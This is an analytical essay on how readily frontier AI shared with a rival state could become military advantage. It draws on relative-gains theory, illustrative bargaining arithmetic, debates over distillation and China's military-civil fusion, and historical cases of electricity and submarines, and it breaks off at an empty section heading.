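# Converting shared frontier AI into military advantage

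## What a rival would receive, and why its military use matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models aren't built for one job, so a model that finds errors in a hospital's billing software can also look for ways to break into someone else's software, and one that summarizes court filings can also summarize intercepted messages. If a state obtains such a model for its hospitals and courts, its armed forces may want to use it too.

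Governments and companies routinely share AI across borders by selling subscriptions, publishing research, releasing models for anyone to download and training foreign students. Most of this sharing is uncontroversial, but it is harder to judge when the recipient is a rival, meaning a state that the giver might one day have to fight, or bargain with under the threat of a fight. Most people have the United States and China in mind, though most of the reasoning applies to any pair of rivals. A state may still have good reasons to share with a rival, such as revenue, joint work on medicine, common safety practices or having something to offer in a negotiation. The worry is that the rival will use its share of the benefit to build military power, leaving the giver poorer or less safe than if it had kept the technology to itself.

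How serious the worry is depends on convertibility, which is how fully, quickly and cheaply a state can turn a gain from cooperation into military power. Sharing AI with a rival is like selling it wheat if convertibility is low enough, and more like selling it artillery shells if convertibility is high. A gain that converts quickly may not convert fully. Help with finding software flaws might convert within days, but only into cyber operations, while knowledge of how to train models might convert into almost any military capability, but only years later and at great expense.

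### What changes hands

Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it. They would usually alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task and typically costs a small fraction of the original training.

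With hosted access, the model's weights stay on its owner's computers. The recipient's staff send the model questions over a network and get answers back. They keep the answers, such as a translated manual, a working program, or a list of flaws in some piece of software, and whatever they have learned about using such tools well. The owner can record what they ask, refuse some kinds of requests, and close one account or a whole country's accounts in an afternoon. But it cannot take back answers they already have, so a list of software flaws is just as useful the day after the account closes.

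A rival that receives a model's weights has the whole model. It can copy the files, run them on a closed network that the giver cannot monitor, and fine-tune the model on military data that the giver has never seen. It can also train the model to stop refusing certain requests. The giver cannot undo any of this. It can ask the recipient to delete the copies, but it has to rely on the recipient's promise to do so. The giver still controls the next model, which matters because a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. The recipient also needs chips to run the model, and a shortage of chips limits how widely it can use it.

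Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. The recipient writes a large set of questions, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The recipient owns the resulting weights, and the new model is usually weaker than the original overall but closest to it in the areas the questions covered. The original model's owner might agree to this, for instance by licensing a collection of outputs. But a customer with hosted access can also gather outputs over time without permission, and the owner might not notice. Hosted access is therefore somewhat less revocable than it looks, because the owner can stop providing new answers, but a model already trained on the old ones will keep working.

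A rival could also receive training know-how, meaning the methods, data practices and experience needed to build a frontier model. Some of it can be written down in documents and code. The rest is held by people who have done it before and know which data to discard and which instabilities in a training run are early signs of an expensive failure. A recipient that absorbs this know-how can build its own models and their successors, provided it also has chips, electricity and data. The giver can recall its engineers, but it can't take back what the recipient has learned. Know-how is probably the slowest transfer to produce anything of military use, and the one that lasts longest.

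Real arrangements mix these forms. A joint laboratory, for example, might use hosted access for its daily work while its staff leak know-how in casual conversation. The power to cut off a recipient is useful only if the provider notices military use in time. That depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology.

### Absolute and relative gains

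Suppose a transfer brings the giver 5 units of benefit and the rival 25. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) defines absolute gains as the direct benefits states receive from cooperating; every party can have them, and in theory an observer can measure them objectively. A relative gain is what one state gains compared with what its partner gains. The giver's absolute gain here is 5, but in relative terms it has fallen behind by 20.

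Relative gains are harder to measure, according to the same article. AI makes this especially difficult, because a government that wanted to know whether it had fallen behind would have to compare, in a common unit, its companies' subscription revenue with the productivity of a foreign economy and the education of foreign engineers.

*Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) argued that falling behind matters to a state even when it is still better off. Grieco was a realist, and realists reason from anarchy, the absence of any world government to protect one state from another. His opponents, the neoliberal institutionalists, accepted that premise but held that institutions could help states cooperate. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes Grieco's central claim that the fundamental goal of a state in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances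 in their relative capabilities". A state with this goal will turn down a deal that gives its partner more, even if its own absolute gains would be large.

Grieco wrote the idea as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

A deal is worth U = V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If V is 5 and W is 25, a state with k = 0.1 values the deal at 5 − 2 = 3 and accepts, while a state with k = 0.5 values it at 5 − 10 = −5 and refuses. The state breaks even when k equals V divided by the gap, which is 0.25 here.

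Much therefore depends on k. Grieco held that it is always above zero, even between allies. According to an anonymous set of study notes on his argument, Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, k is lower among long-term allies who face a common enemy, and higher when a state is in relative decline or when the gains convert easily into military capabilities. The notes are a secondhand summary and deserve limited weight, but the last factor they list amounts to convertibility. This means k depends on both the relationship (ally or adversary, rising or declining) and the goods in question. Two governments could agree about how hostile a rival is and still disagree about k, because they disagree about what an army can do with a language model.

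Lieshout found that Grieco's formula is less strict than the verbal rule it accompanies. He imagines a state that expects 25 from a deal in which its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula, but it could as easily be a defect in the rule, under which a state would refuse a very large gain because its partner gained one unit more.

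His other complaint, which bears more directly on AI, is that Grieco counts gains from zero when he should count them from what each state expects without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The same correction applies to the rival's gains. If the rival would have built a comparable model itself within the year, W is the value of having the model some months sooner, which may be well below 25.

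The evidence that states behave as Grieco thought comes mostly from trade. According to the Knowt notes, he tested the idea on six codes of conduct produced by the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. The European Community resisted deeper cooperation on government procurement and technical standards, where it stood to gain substantially in absolute terms but saw the United States gaining more. The codes worked better where it was content with its relative position. This is suggestive, but the two sides were military allies, and European caution about procurement rules is unlikely to have reflected fear of the American army. Liberman (1996) argued more generally in *Trading with the Enemy* that studies claiming to show states seeking relative gains had failed to separate the pursuit of security from the pursuit of prosperity. A government may protect its industries from a partner's for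 reasons unrelated to war.

### Why a state might care about the gap without minding it

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, located the concern for relative gains somewhere else. Grieco had written it into what states want. Powell derived it from the constraints they face. **

The teaching essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (last updated in 2025) notes that economists assume a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopolist or one of many competitors. The firm behaves differently in the two markets, but nobody concludes that its tastes have changed.

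Powell's states are like those firms. Each wants to maximize its own total payoff over time, and W is not part of its preferences. The two can cooperate in an early round, and one may gain more than the other. Either can use force in a later round, when the state that gained more has more to fight with and so a better chance of winning. Winning would bring it things it wants for their own sake, such as territory or its way in a dispute, so its relative advantage becomes an absolute gain for it and an absolute loss for the other state. The state that would fall behind can foresee this in the early round. It subtracts the expected loss from what the deal offers and refuses if the result is negative. It bases that decision only on its own payoffs, though to an observer it looks like a state that begrudges its partner's success.

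Whether cooperation survives then depends on how much the states would lose by fighting. If even the favored state would end up worse off by starting a war, its threat to attack is empty, the gap does no harm, and cooperation continues. If the losses would be small, the favored state can use the gap to threaten its rival, and cooperation that would have benefited both states collapses.

Repeated play, game theory's usual remedy for mistrust, does not solve the problem. The teaching essay uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Two players who both defect lose 5 each per round, and two who both cooperate lose 1 each. Over three rounds, each player would lose 15 if both defected and 3 if both cooperated, so both would gain from cooperating. But this comparison holds only if both players are still there in the third round, with the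 same choices open to them. It fails if one player can use its winnings from the first round to eliminate the other.

Powell (1996) later argued that the danger of war depends on how far the status quo division of benefits differs from the distribution of power. When the two roughly match, a war would on average produce the division that already exists, so the gain from fighting is too small to outweigh the losses. On this account, a transfer is dangerous when it creates a disparity. The same weights could therefore be harmless or destabilizing, depending on who receives them.

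### An illustration with numbers

The figures that follow are an illustration. They describe no real pair of states.

Two states split a prize worth 100 equally, so each has 50. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is therefore worth an expected 50 − 10 = 40 to each, less than the 50 it already has, so neither can credibly threaten war.

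Now the giver makes the transfer from before: 5 for itself, 25 for the rival, a gap of 20. Let each unit of the gap add c percentage points to the rival's chance of winning. This c is convertibility boiled down to one number. The rival's chance becomes 50 + 20c percent, and its payoff from war becomes 40 + 20c. (Both states keep their 5 and 25 whether they fight or not, so those amounts drop out of the rival's choice.)

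The rival's threat becomes credible once c passes 0.5, because 40 + 20c then exceeds 50. At c = 0.5, the rival has a 60 percent chance of winning. Above that threshold, the giver does best to keep the peace by raising the rival's share to 40 + 20c, because war would leave it with less. The giver then has 60 − 20c of the prize plus 5 from the transfer, for a total of 65 − 20c. It would have had 50 without the transfer, so it is worse off once c passes 0.75.

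Between the two thresholds, the rival extracts something, but the giver still gains overall. At c = 0.6, the giver concedes 2 and keeps 3 of its 5. At c = 1, it concedes 10, so the transfer leaves it worse off.

A higher cost of war pushes both thresholds up:

| Cost of war to each state | Rival can extract concessions once c passes | Giver is worse off on balance once c passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
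| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 50 | never | never |

Each extra unit of cost adds 0.05 to both. The difference between them stays at 0.25, which is the giver's gain of 5 divided by the gap of 20. In the last row, convertibility no longer matters. At c = 2.5 the rival is certain to win, but a victory worth 100 at a cost of 50 leaves it with the 50 it already had.

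Grieco's k follows from the same arithmetic. Dividing the giver's concession, 20c − 10, by the gap of 20 gives c − 0.5. This is how much the giver loses per unit of gap, which is what k represents in the formula. Below c = 0.5 the giver loses nothing and k is zero. At c = 0.75, k reaches 0.25, the break-even value from earlier. In this simple model, k is therefore convertibility minus a discount for the cost of war, not a preference. It can be zero even between bitter rivals, which Grieco would not accept.

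Several of the assumptions favor the giver. One is that it can secure peace by conceding the least the rival would accept. If the rival can set the terms instead, it can push the giver down to what the giver would get from fighting, 40 − 20c. The giver is then worse off as soon as the threat is credible, so the interval between the thresholds disappears.

The starting point also matters, as Powell's remark about disparity would suggest. Suppose the rival begins with a 30 percent chance of winning but still holds half the prize. Now the giver has the credible threat, since war is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it and it holds only 50. A transfer with c at 0.5 raises the rival's chance to 40 percent and lowers the giver's payoff from war to 50, which removes the threat. War becomes less likely, but the giver has given up leverage worth 10 for a benefit of 5. Whether that matters to the giver depends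 on whether it ever meant to use the leverage.

Sharing AI between two nuclear-armed states can be risky even though the cost of all-out war between them presumably belongs near the bottom row of the table, because states also use force in less costly ways. A cyber operation or a better-informed spy service has a low cost, and the stakes in any single episode are smaller. Suppose the prize is 20 and the cost of fighting is 2, with the transfer unchanged. The rival can again extract concessions once c passes 0.5, because that threshold depends on the cost of fighting as a share of the prize. The giver is not worse off on balance until c passes 1.75, since it has so little to lose in one dispute. But such disputes recur. At c = 1 the giver loses 2 in each of them, and the third uses up its gain.

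A delay before the rival can use the technology militarily favors the giver, because states value a payoff less the later it comes. Lieshout builds this assumption into his restatement of realism. In the original example with c = 1, the giver concedes 10. If the rival's armed forces need five years to absorb the technology, and the giver discounts the loss by a fifth for each year of delay, the loss counts as about 3.3 today, less than the 5 the giver gets now.

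The giver can also try to narrow the gap itself. Suppose it supplied hosted access and can cut it off when a crisis begins, leaving the rival with only 10 of its 25. The gap falls from 20 to 5, and the thresholds rise to 2 and 3. This reduction isn't possible if the giver shared weights or know-how. Alternatively, a side payment of 5 from the rival would make the split 10 and 20, and the thresholds would become 1 and 2. The Knowt notes mention side payments, and clauses that let a state leave or renegotiate when the distribution of gains turns against it, as ways of making lopsided cooperation tolerable. An exit clause helps the giver only to the extent that it can withdraw what it supplied.

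### The cost of arming when nobody fights

In the illustration, the giver loses by making concessions. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes another way to lose, through military spending. In its model, two states choose each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter attack and seize territory, but they also influence how the states settle disputed issues, so each side has a reason to want more of them even in peacetime. The states can cooperate by limiting this competition, but only up to what Fearon calls the war constraint, beyond which one of them would rather attack.

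The constraint tightens through a feedback loop. Arming to deter is expensive, and the expense makes peace less attractive to the state that bears it. That state is then more tempted to attack, so its neighbor must arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less attractive to the neighbor too. Fearon distinguishes this from the security dilemma, in which contented states arm because they cannot be sure that others are contented.

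The earlier numbers, again only illustrative, show the effect. If each state must spend 6 on arms to keep the peace, and the winner of a war can stop spending, then peace is worth 44 to each state and war is still worth 40. The rival's threat becomes credible once 40 + 20c exceeds 44, which happens above c = 0.2 instead of 0.5. Heavily armed rivals are therefore closer to this threshold before any technology is transferred.

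A country that gives AI to a rival can therefore lose without conceding anything. If the AI makes the rival's forces more effective and the giver has to spend another 6 to counter them, that spending more than cancels the benefit of 5, even if no one attacks or makes a demand. A government that looked only for wars and ultimatums would miss this loss.

Fearon's account also answers part of Grieco's complaint about Powell's model. In their exchange with Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called the model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell's reply discussed the value of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. In Fearon's model, arms shape the outcome of ordinary disputes, so a state has reason to care about relative gains even when it expects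 no war. No model of this kind can settle whether governments would also care simply because they dislike being overtaken.

### More than two states

The argument so far assumes two states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters less when there are more than two. It also matters much less when the states' absolute gains do not already form a prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that relative gains could not sustain the realist critique, though they might affect which states cooperate with each other when a few dominate.

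A rough calculation shows why the deal looks better to the giver when there are more states. It uses Grieco's formula with k set to 1, and compares the giver's gain with the average gain of all the other states, where only the rival receives anything. With one other state, the deal is worth 5 − (25 − 5) = −15 to the giver. With two others, their average gain is 12.5 and the deal is worth −2.5. With five others, their average gain is 5, the same as the giver's, so the deal is worth its full 5, although the giver has fallen behind the rival while moving ahead of the other four.

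In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal answered with a further proof that his central result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) argued that the existing analysis rested on two inaccurate implicit assumptions.

The weak point in the rough calculation is that it averages over the other states, when a state does not fear them all equally. If the giver puts four-fifths of the weight on the one rival it might fight, the deal with five others is worth −10, most of the way back to the two-state answer. Lieshout's argument that large differences in capability make a state less sensitive to gaps also implies that the concern should be strongest between near equals. Only a few states can build frontier models, and the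 one each worries about is usually another of the few, so the two-state case is a better first approximation for AI than for trade in general.

Liberman argued that gaps in economic gains are less dangerous when there are several great powers, in part because alliances shift. He cited Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second as cases suggesting that relative economic gains are not very important in such a world. But both pairs of states ended up at war with each other, so the cases are much better evidence that governments gave the gap little weight than that they were right to do so.

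Liberman also argued that when there are several powers, a state is unlikely to improve its security by cutting back cooperation, and that it must consider how much economic conflict makes a potential enemy more threatening. The arithmetic supports the first point. Suppose the giver refuses, and a third state supplies the rival with the same technology and gains the 5 instead. The giver now has nothing and the rival has 25. By Grieco's formula, with k at 1 and ignoring the third state's gain, refusing leaves the giver at −25, while sharing would leave it at −15. A state that cares intensely about relative gains should then prefer to be the supplier. Refusal protects it only if the rival cannot get similar technology elsewhere or build it at home.

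## The case that shared capability converts readily

Many American analysts and officials believe that shared AI is easy to convert into military advantage. In its strongest form, their argument is that general-purpose models already do much of what an army needs done, such as translating, writing code and identifying objects in images. Copying a trained model costs little, and adapting the copy to military work costs far less than the original training. In China, civilian technology firms also supply the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so whatever strengthens those firms will reach the PLA, whether or not the giver intended it. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025), from the advocacy group American Compass, makes the bluntest version of the argument, saying that any export of advanced AI chips to China "must be understood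 as supporting its military".

### From civilian tasks to military ones

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to missiles or tanks. In one of his examples, software that tags vacation photos performs the same underlying task, image recognition, as software that labels drone footage for Project Maven, an American military program. He also argued that a self-flying version of the Reaper, an armed drone that a pilot flies from a distance, would look identical from the outside because only the software would differ.

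Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, in which each system does a single job, so the photos and the drones still needed separate systems. Frontier models widen the overlap between civilian and military uses, since a single model can do both jobs. But Horowitz thought that some of the most important military uses might have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition needs extra protection in war against enemies who try to hack or fool it. The overlap is probably greater for programming and intelligence analysis than for weapons.

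Copying is the easier step in the argument to defend. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) estimated that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, roughly what an external hard drive holds. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Whoever obtains the weights gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build it. Toner was describing theft, but a lawful recipient would avoid the same work and expense.

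*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) illustrates the cost of adaptation with a 2023 Stanford project. The researchers spent $600 to produce a model that followed instructions about as well as one that had cost far more to develop. Elbaum compares this with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama model. However, the Stanford team started with Llama's weights and fine-tuned them on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 covered only the adaptation of an existing model. A chatbot that follows instructions is also far from being a system that an army would trust in combat.

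A rival with only hosted access would have to rely on distillation, and people who warn about distillation disagree about how much it yields. Anthropic warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memo quoted by Asia Times that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to Toner, rivals can use distillation to speed up or replace some phases of development but not to steal a whole model, and the size of the boost is unclear from the public evidence. Anthropic sells the models that its competitors are copying and has long supported export controls on chips, so its account deserves more caution than Toner's.

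The last step in the argument is specific to China. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that China's defense conglomerates have struggled to develop the technologies the PLA wants. The PLA has increasingly turned to commercial firms instead, under a government strategy called military-civil fusion. In April 2026, two of these CSET analysts, McFaul and Bresnick, argued in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that slowing China's commercial labs would also hamper the PLA. To their knowledge, these labs make China's most capable models, and PLA units have asked suppliers for systems that use them. They acknowledge that public procurement notices cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI, but point out that it can use models whose weights are public, such as those of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The lab would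 not need to agree to this use or know about it.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, describes a slower route through industry. Cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks, and their use there generates data that can improve later models. A model used only in factories could therefore contribute to a better one that the PLA adopts.

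### What officials and companies want done

Most of the policy debate has been about what Chinese firms take without permission. Kratsios's memo accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlighted two harms from the memo, cheaper rival products and models without their safeguards. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies named six Chinese firms and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Anthropic warned that foreign labs can feed what they extract into "military, intelligence, and surveillance systems".

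Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* relies on the same connection to justify sanctions in stages. The United States would first restrict exports to the labs responsible, then sanction the individuals and account resellers involved, and finally impose full blocking sanctions on the labs if they still persisted.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes a narrower policy that would punish industrial-scale fraud but leave distillation itself legal, because every AI lab uses it and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He writes that stopping the attacks "will slow, not stop, Chinese progress", and he credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Fedasiuk thus agrees that capability spreads easily between countries,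 but he doesn't treat borrowed capability as the main source of Chinese strength.

An invited partner would presumably get more than a thief, possibly including weights and help using them. If stolen outputs reach the PLA, shared ones probably will too. But an agreement to share would add less the more a rival already takes.

### Why know-how causes the most worry

Training know-how is the only transfer that the giver can neither cut off nor count on to lose its value over time. Toner counts it among "algorithmic secrets", along with model designs, training recipes and new research ideas. Such a secret often takes only a few sentences to state, perhaps just one. Researchers carry it in their heads when they move to another company or country, so a customs officer can't find it the way they could find a hard drive.

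The recipient can also use know-how from the partnership to build models that no license covers. If the giver licenses a model for civilian use only, the license can cover that model and perhaps any version the recipient fine-tunes from it. But if the recipient's engineers learn how to keep a large training run stable, they can train a different model on their own data. The new model contains nothing the giver licensed, and nobody could tell from its weights which lessons came from the partnership.

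According to Toner, AI companies generally treat model weights as the most important thing to protect. That makes sense for a firm that depends on revenue from its current model, but a government expecting decades of rivalry has more reason to fear losing know-how. A country that obtained the know-how would still need chips, and Elbaum puts China's share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 15 percent, against about three-quarters for the United States. Better methods, however, let a country do more with the chips it has. People who think conversion is slow reply that the most valuable know-how is tacit, meaning engineers can acquire it only through practice.

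### Easy conversion and the balance of power

Even if all of this is true, sharing may not shift the balance of power. Horowitz's claim was conditional. If commercial development drives military AI, he argued, the technology will probably spread quickly to armed forces around the world. Early adopters will then struggle to keep their lead, and the gaps between the United States and China, and among other states, will narrow. But if the important uses come from closed military research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leaders may pull further ahead.

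Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, also argued that a technology's political effects depend on its nature and on how far the public sector drives it. His main examples were nuclear weapons and the Internet. He held that general-purpose technology developed by private firms tends to have a levelling effect. Frontier models are an awkward fit because private firms build them, but training one is extremely expensive. They would have a levelling effect mainly because latecomers can copy them.

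Fast spread also weakens the case for refusing to share, since the rival would soon get the technology elsewhere. Supporters of restrictions must therefore believe that copying is much easier than inventing, so that a rival without access would fall behind for long enough to matter. Bresnick (2026) takes roughly this position in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. He describes export controls as "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time" and accepts that some military AI, particularly computer vision, doesn't necessarily need advanced chips.

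Even then, having a technology is different from gaining power through it. Horowitz notes that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power rapidly. McFaul and Bresnick write that American computing power "will likely strengthen" Chinese military AI and that the PLA "will benefit" from civilian advances, but they say only that the PLA's use of AI "may" blunt American advantages.

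Elbaum writes that "military predominance is a derivative of AI model supremacy", although he adds that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper noted that the comparison is limited because only states had nuclear weapons, whereas private firms build AI and make it widely available.

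Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, worked out when a transfer would hurt the giver even if the technology converted perfectly. In their model, a technology leader and a laggard each divide their resources between guns and butter, and better technology raises a country's output of guns and butter equally. In peace, each country consumes its own butter. In a conflict, they fight over the combined supply, and each gets a share that depends on its guns. Improving the laggard's technology raises total output but also leads both countries to arm more heavily. The laggard always gains on balance, but the leader can lose if the laggard starts far behind and conflict is likely enough.

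A simplified example shows how. Assume that conflict is certain, that each country's share of the butter equals its share of the guns, and that the leader's resources, adjusted for technology, are 100. If each country arms to maximize what it ends up with, the results are:

| Laggard's resources | Leader's guns | Laggard's guns | Leader ends up with | Laggard ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.2 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 23.2 |
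| 20 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A very weak laggard spends all its resources on arms because it gains more by seizing goods than by producing them. Until its resources reach 33.3, it puts any increase into arms, and the leader loses. Beyond that point the laggard also produces goods, and the leader's position recovers. A leader facing a laggard at 20 would therefore lose from a transfer that raised the laggard to 33.3 and gain from one that raised it to 100. A recipient that can make only partial use of the technology may still be dangerous, which helps explain why Camacho and colleagues find that the leader has an incentive to block a transfer when the laggard's capacity to absorb technology is limited.

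The model gives less support to alarm about China, which is not far behind. It also fixes the probability of conflict in advance, so it leaves out the danger Powell identified, that a transfer could itself make an attack worthwhile. Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a proxy for conflict. Leaders transferred less technology to laggards when the two were in conflict, when the technology gap was wider, or when the laggard was less able to absorb the technology. These results fit the model, but they do not show whether the leaders were right to be cautious.

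### If the leading power converts faster

A country that leads in frontier AI could share its models and still stay ahead if its armed forces turned each new model into military power sooner than its rival's did. To achieve this, Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive use of important new models before their public release and a faster way to tune them on fresh military data. He argues that because new frontier models appear every four to six months, the United States would be launching the next one by the time an adversary had copied and deployed the last.

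Some analysts doubt that the American military is adopting AI fast enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes the military as "stuck in experimentation mode". Horowitz warned that leading militaries often struggle with technologies that disrupt their organization, because it is hard to argue for change inside a force that believes it is already ahead.

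A leader that converts AI quickly would still lose some of its lead by sharing a model. Suppose the leader fields a model 6 months after finishing it, and the rival needs 18 months from the day it gets access. If both have access from the start, the leader is 12 months ahead. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag behind American frontier models at about seven months. If the rival has to wait that long for a comparable model of its own, the leader is 19 months ahead. Sharing therefore shortens the lead by seven months, however quickly the leader converts the model, because the leader has it either way. By the same arithmetic, sharing one model can't shorten the lead by more than seven months, but sharing know-how could, since it might shorten the wait for every later model.

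The two sides' gains may also not cancel out. If AI makes submarines easier to find, the navy that depends more on hiding them could end up worse off even if it has the better search software. McFaul and Bresnick worry about this kind of loss at sea and in space. Faster conversion would help the United States there only if it produced a way to protect American submarines and satellites.

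## The case that conversion is slow and depends on the recipient

An army that receives a model is no stronger until it has connected the model to its networks, fed it data, tested it and taught people to use it. Some political scientists expect this work to take decades. They also think its pace depends more on the country's civilian economy than on the model itself. Most of their evidence comes from older technologies, including electricity, battleships and stealth fighters.

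### General-purpose technologies and armed forces

The main theory comes from *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), which starts from what economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, finds uses almost everywhere, and pays off fully only once other things change around it. Electricity is the standard example. It made factories much more productive only after they scrapped the layout in which one central steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and gave each machine its own motor.

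Ding and Dafoe call the change that a general-purpose technology brings to armed forces a general-purpose military transformation. They expect its effects to be broad, because the technology makes many military tasks somewhat easier and seldom yields one decisive weapon. They also expect the effects to come late, because armed forces must first retrain people and reorganize. The effects are partly indirect, since the technology makes the whole economy more productive, which allows it to make more and better arms.

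Even if a rival kept a promise to use shared AI only in its hospitals and factories, its better factories would still add to its military power. Interviewed by Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding called economic power the most fungible kind of power because a country can convert it into military strength.

Ding and Dafoe also conclude that general-purpose technology favors armed forces with close ties to a strong civilian industry. Such technology has far more uses in civilian life than in war, so civilian firms drive its development, and armed forces have to get engineers, equipment and technical standards from them. Horowitz and Drezner, by contrast, expected general-purpose technology to narrow the gaps between countries.

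### Electricity and submarines

Ding and Dafoe tested the theory on electricity. Armies and navies slowly adopted searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electrical firing of guns, rather than the electric rays that popular writers of the 1890s expected to revolutionize war. The dynamo existed by 1866 and the transformer by 1886, but even the quickest forces did not widely adopt key military inventions until just before the First World War.

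Some of the delay came from a shortage of skilled people. The US Army paid electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills earned about $100. In the US Navy, the delay came from senior officers, who saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully.

The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Britain had a strong civilian electrical industry, and in the First World War its forces made effective use of wireless communication, electrical control of naval guns, and radio intelligence against German submarines. Russia's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The Russian military tried hard to make up for this by training scientists and subsidizing domestic firms, with some success. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean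 War, and in 1904 it pioneered jamming enemy radio. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans captured 100,000 men.

Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which the same two countries adopted in the same period, to test whether poverty or a backward military culture explained Russia's trouble. Submarines also changed how navies fought, but they had few uses outside war and not many within it. Russia came much closer to keeping pace with them. It had 18 submarines before the war, its best classes matched the best foreign ones, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. If poverty or military culture had been the main trouble, Russia should have done about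 as badly with submarines as with telephones. Its civilian shipbuilding was weak as well, which suggests that a narrow technology can do without a strong civilian base.

The comparison therefore controls for factors that affected both technologies alike, including each country's wealth, the culture and competence of its armed forces, and the military rivalries of the time, but not for other differences between a telephone and a submarine. Russia needed, at a guess, a few hundred specialists for its submarines, but signalers and equipment for armies spread across a continent. Its failure could have come from the scale of the task rather than the general-purpose nature of electricity. The two technologies also overlap. The submarines were diesel-electric, so Russia could evidently obtain electrical machinery in small amounts. The parity in submarines was also loose, since British submarines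 sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic and Russia's Bars class sank eight.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and add that its lessons apply to AI only to the extent that the technology and the international setting are comparable. Evidence from two technologies in two countries can make a theory plausible, but it isn't enough to establish how often the theory holds or how weak a civilian industry must be before an army falls behind.

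Russia's electrical industry relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and when the war cut off imports, Russian firms could not make their own. A recipient with hosted access to AI could be cut off in the same way, whereas one with the weights could keep using the model. Russia still did well with mines despite its weak industry overall, so a recipient's general backwardness is little reassurance to a giver that fears one particular use of AI.

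### Whether China resembles Britain or Russia

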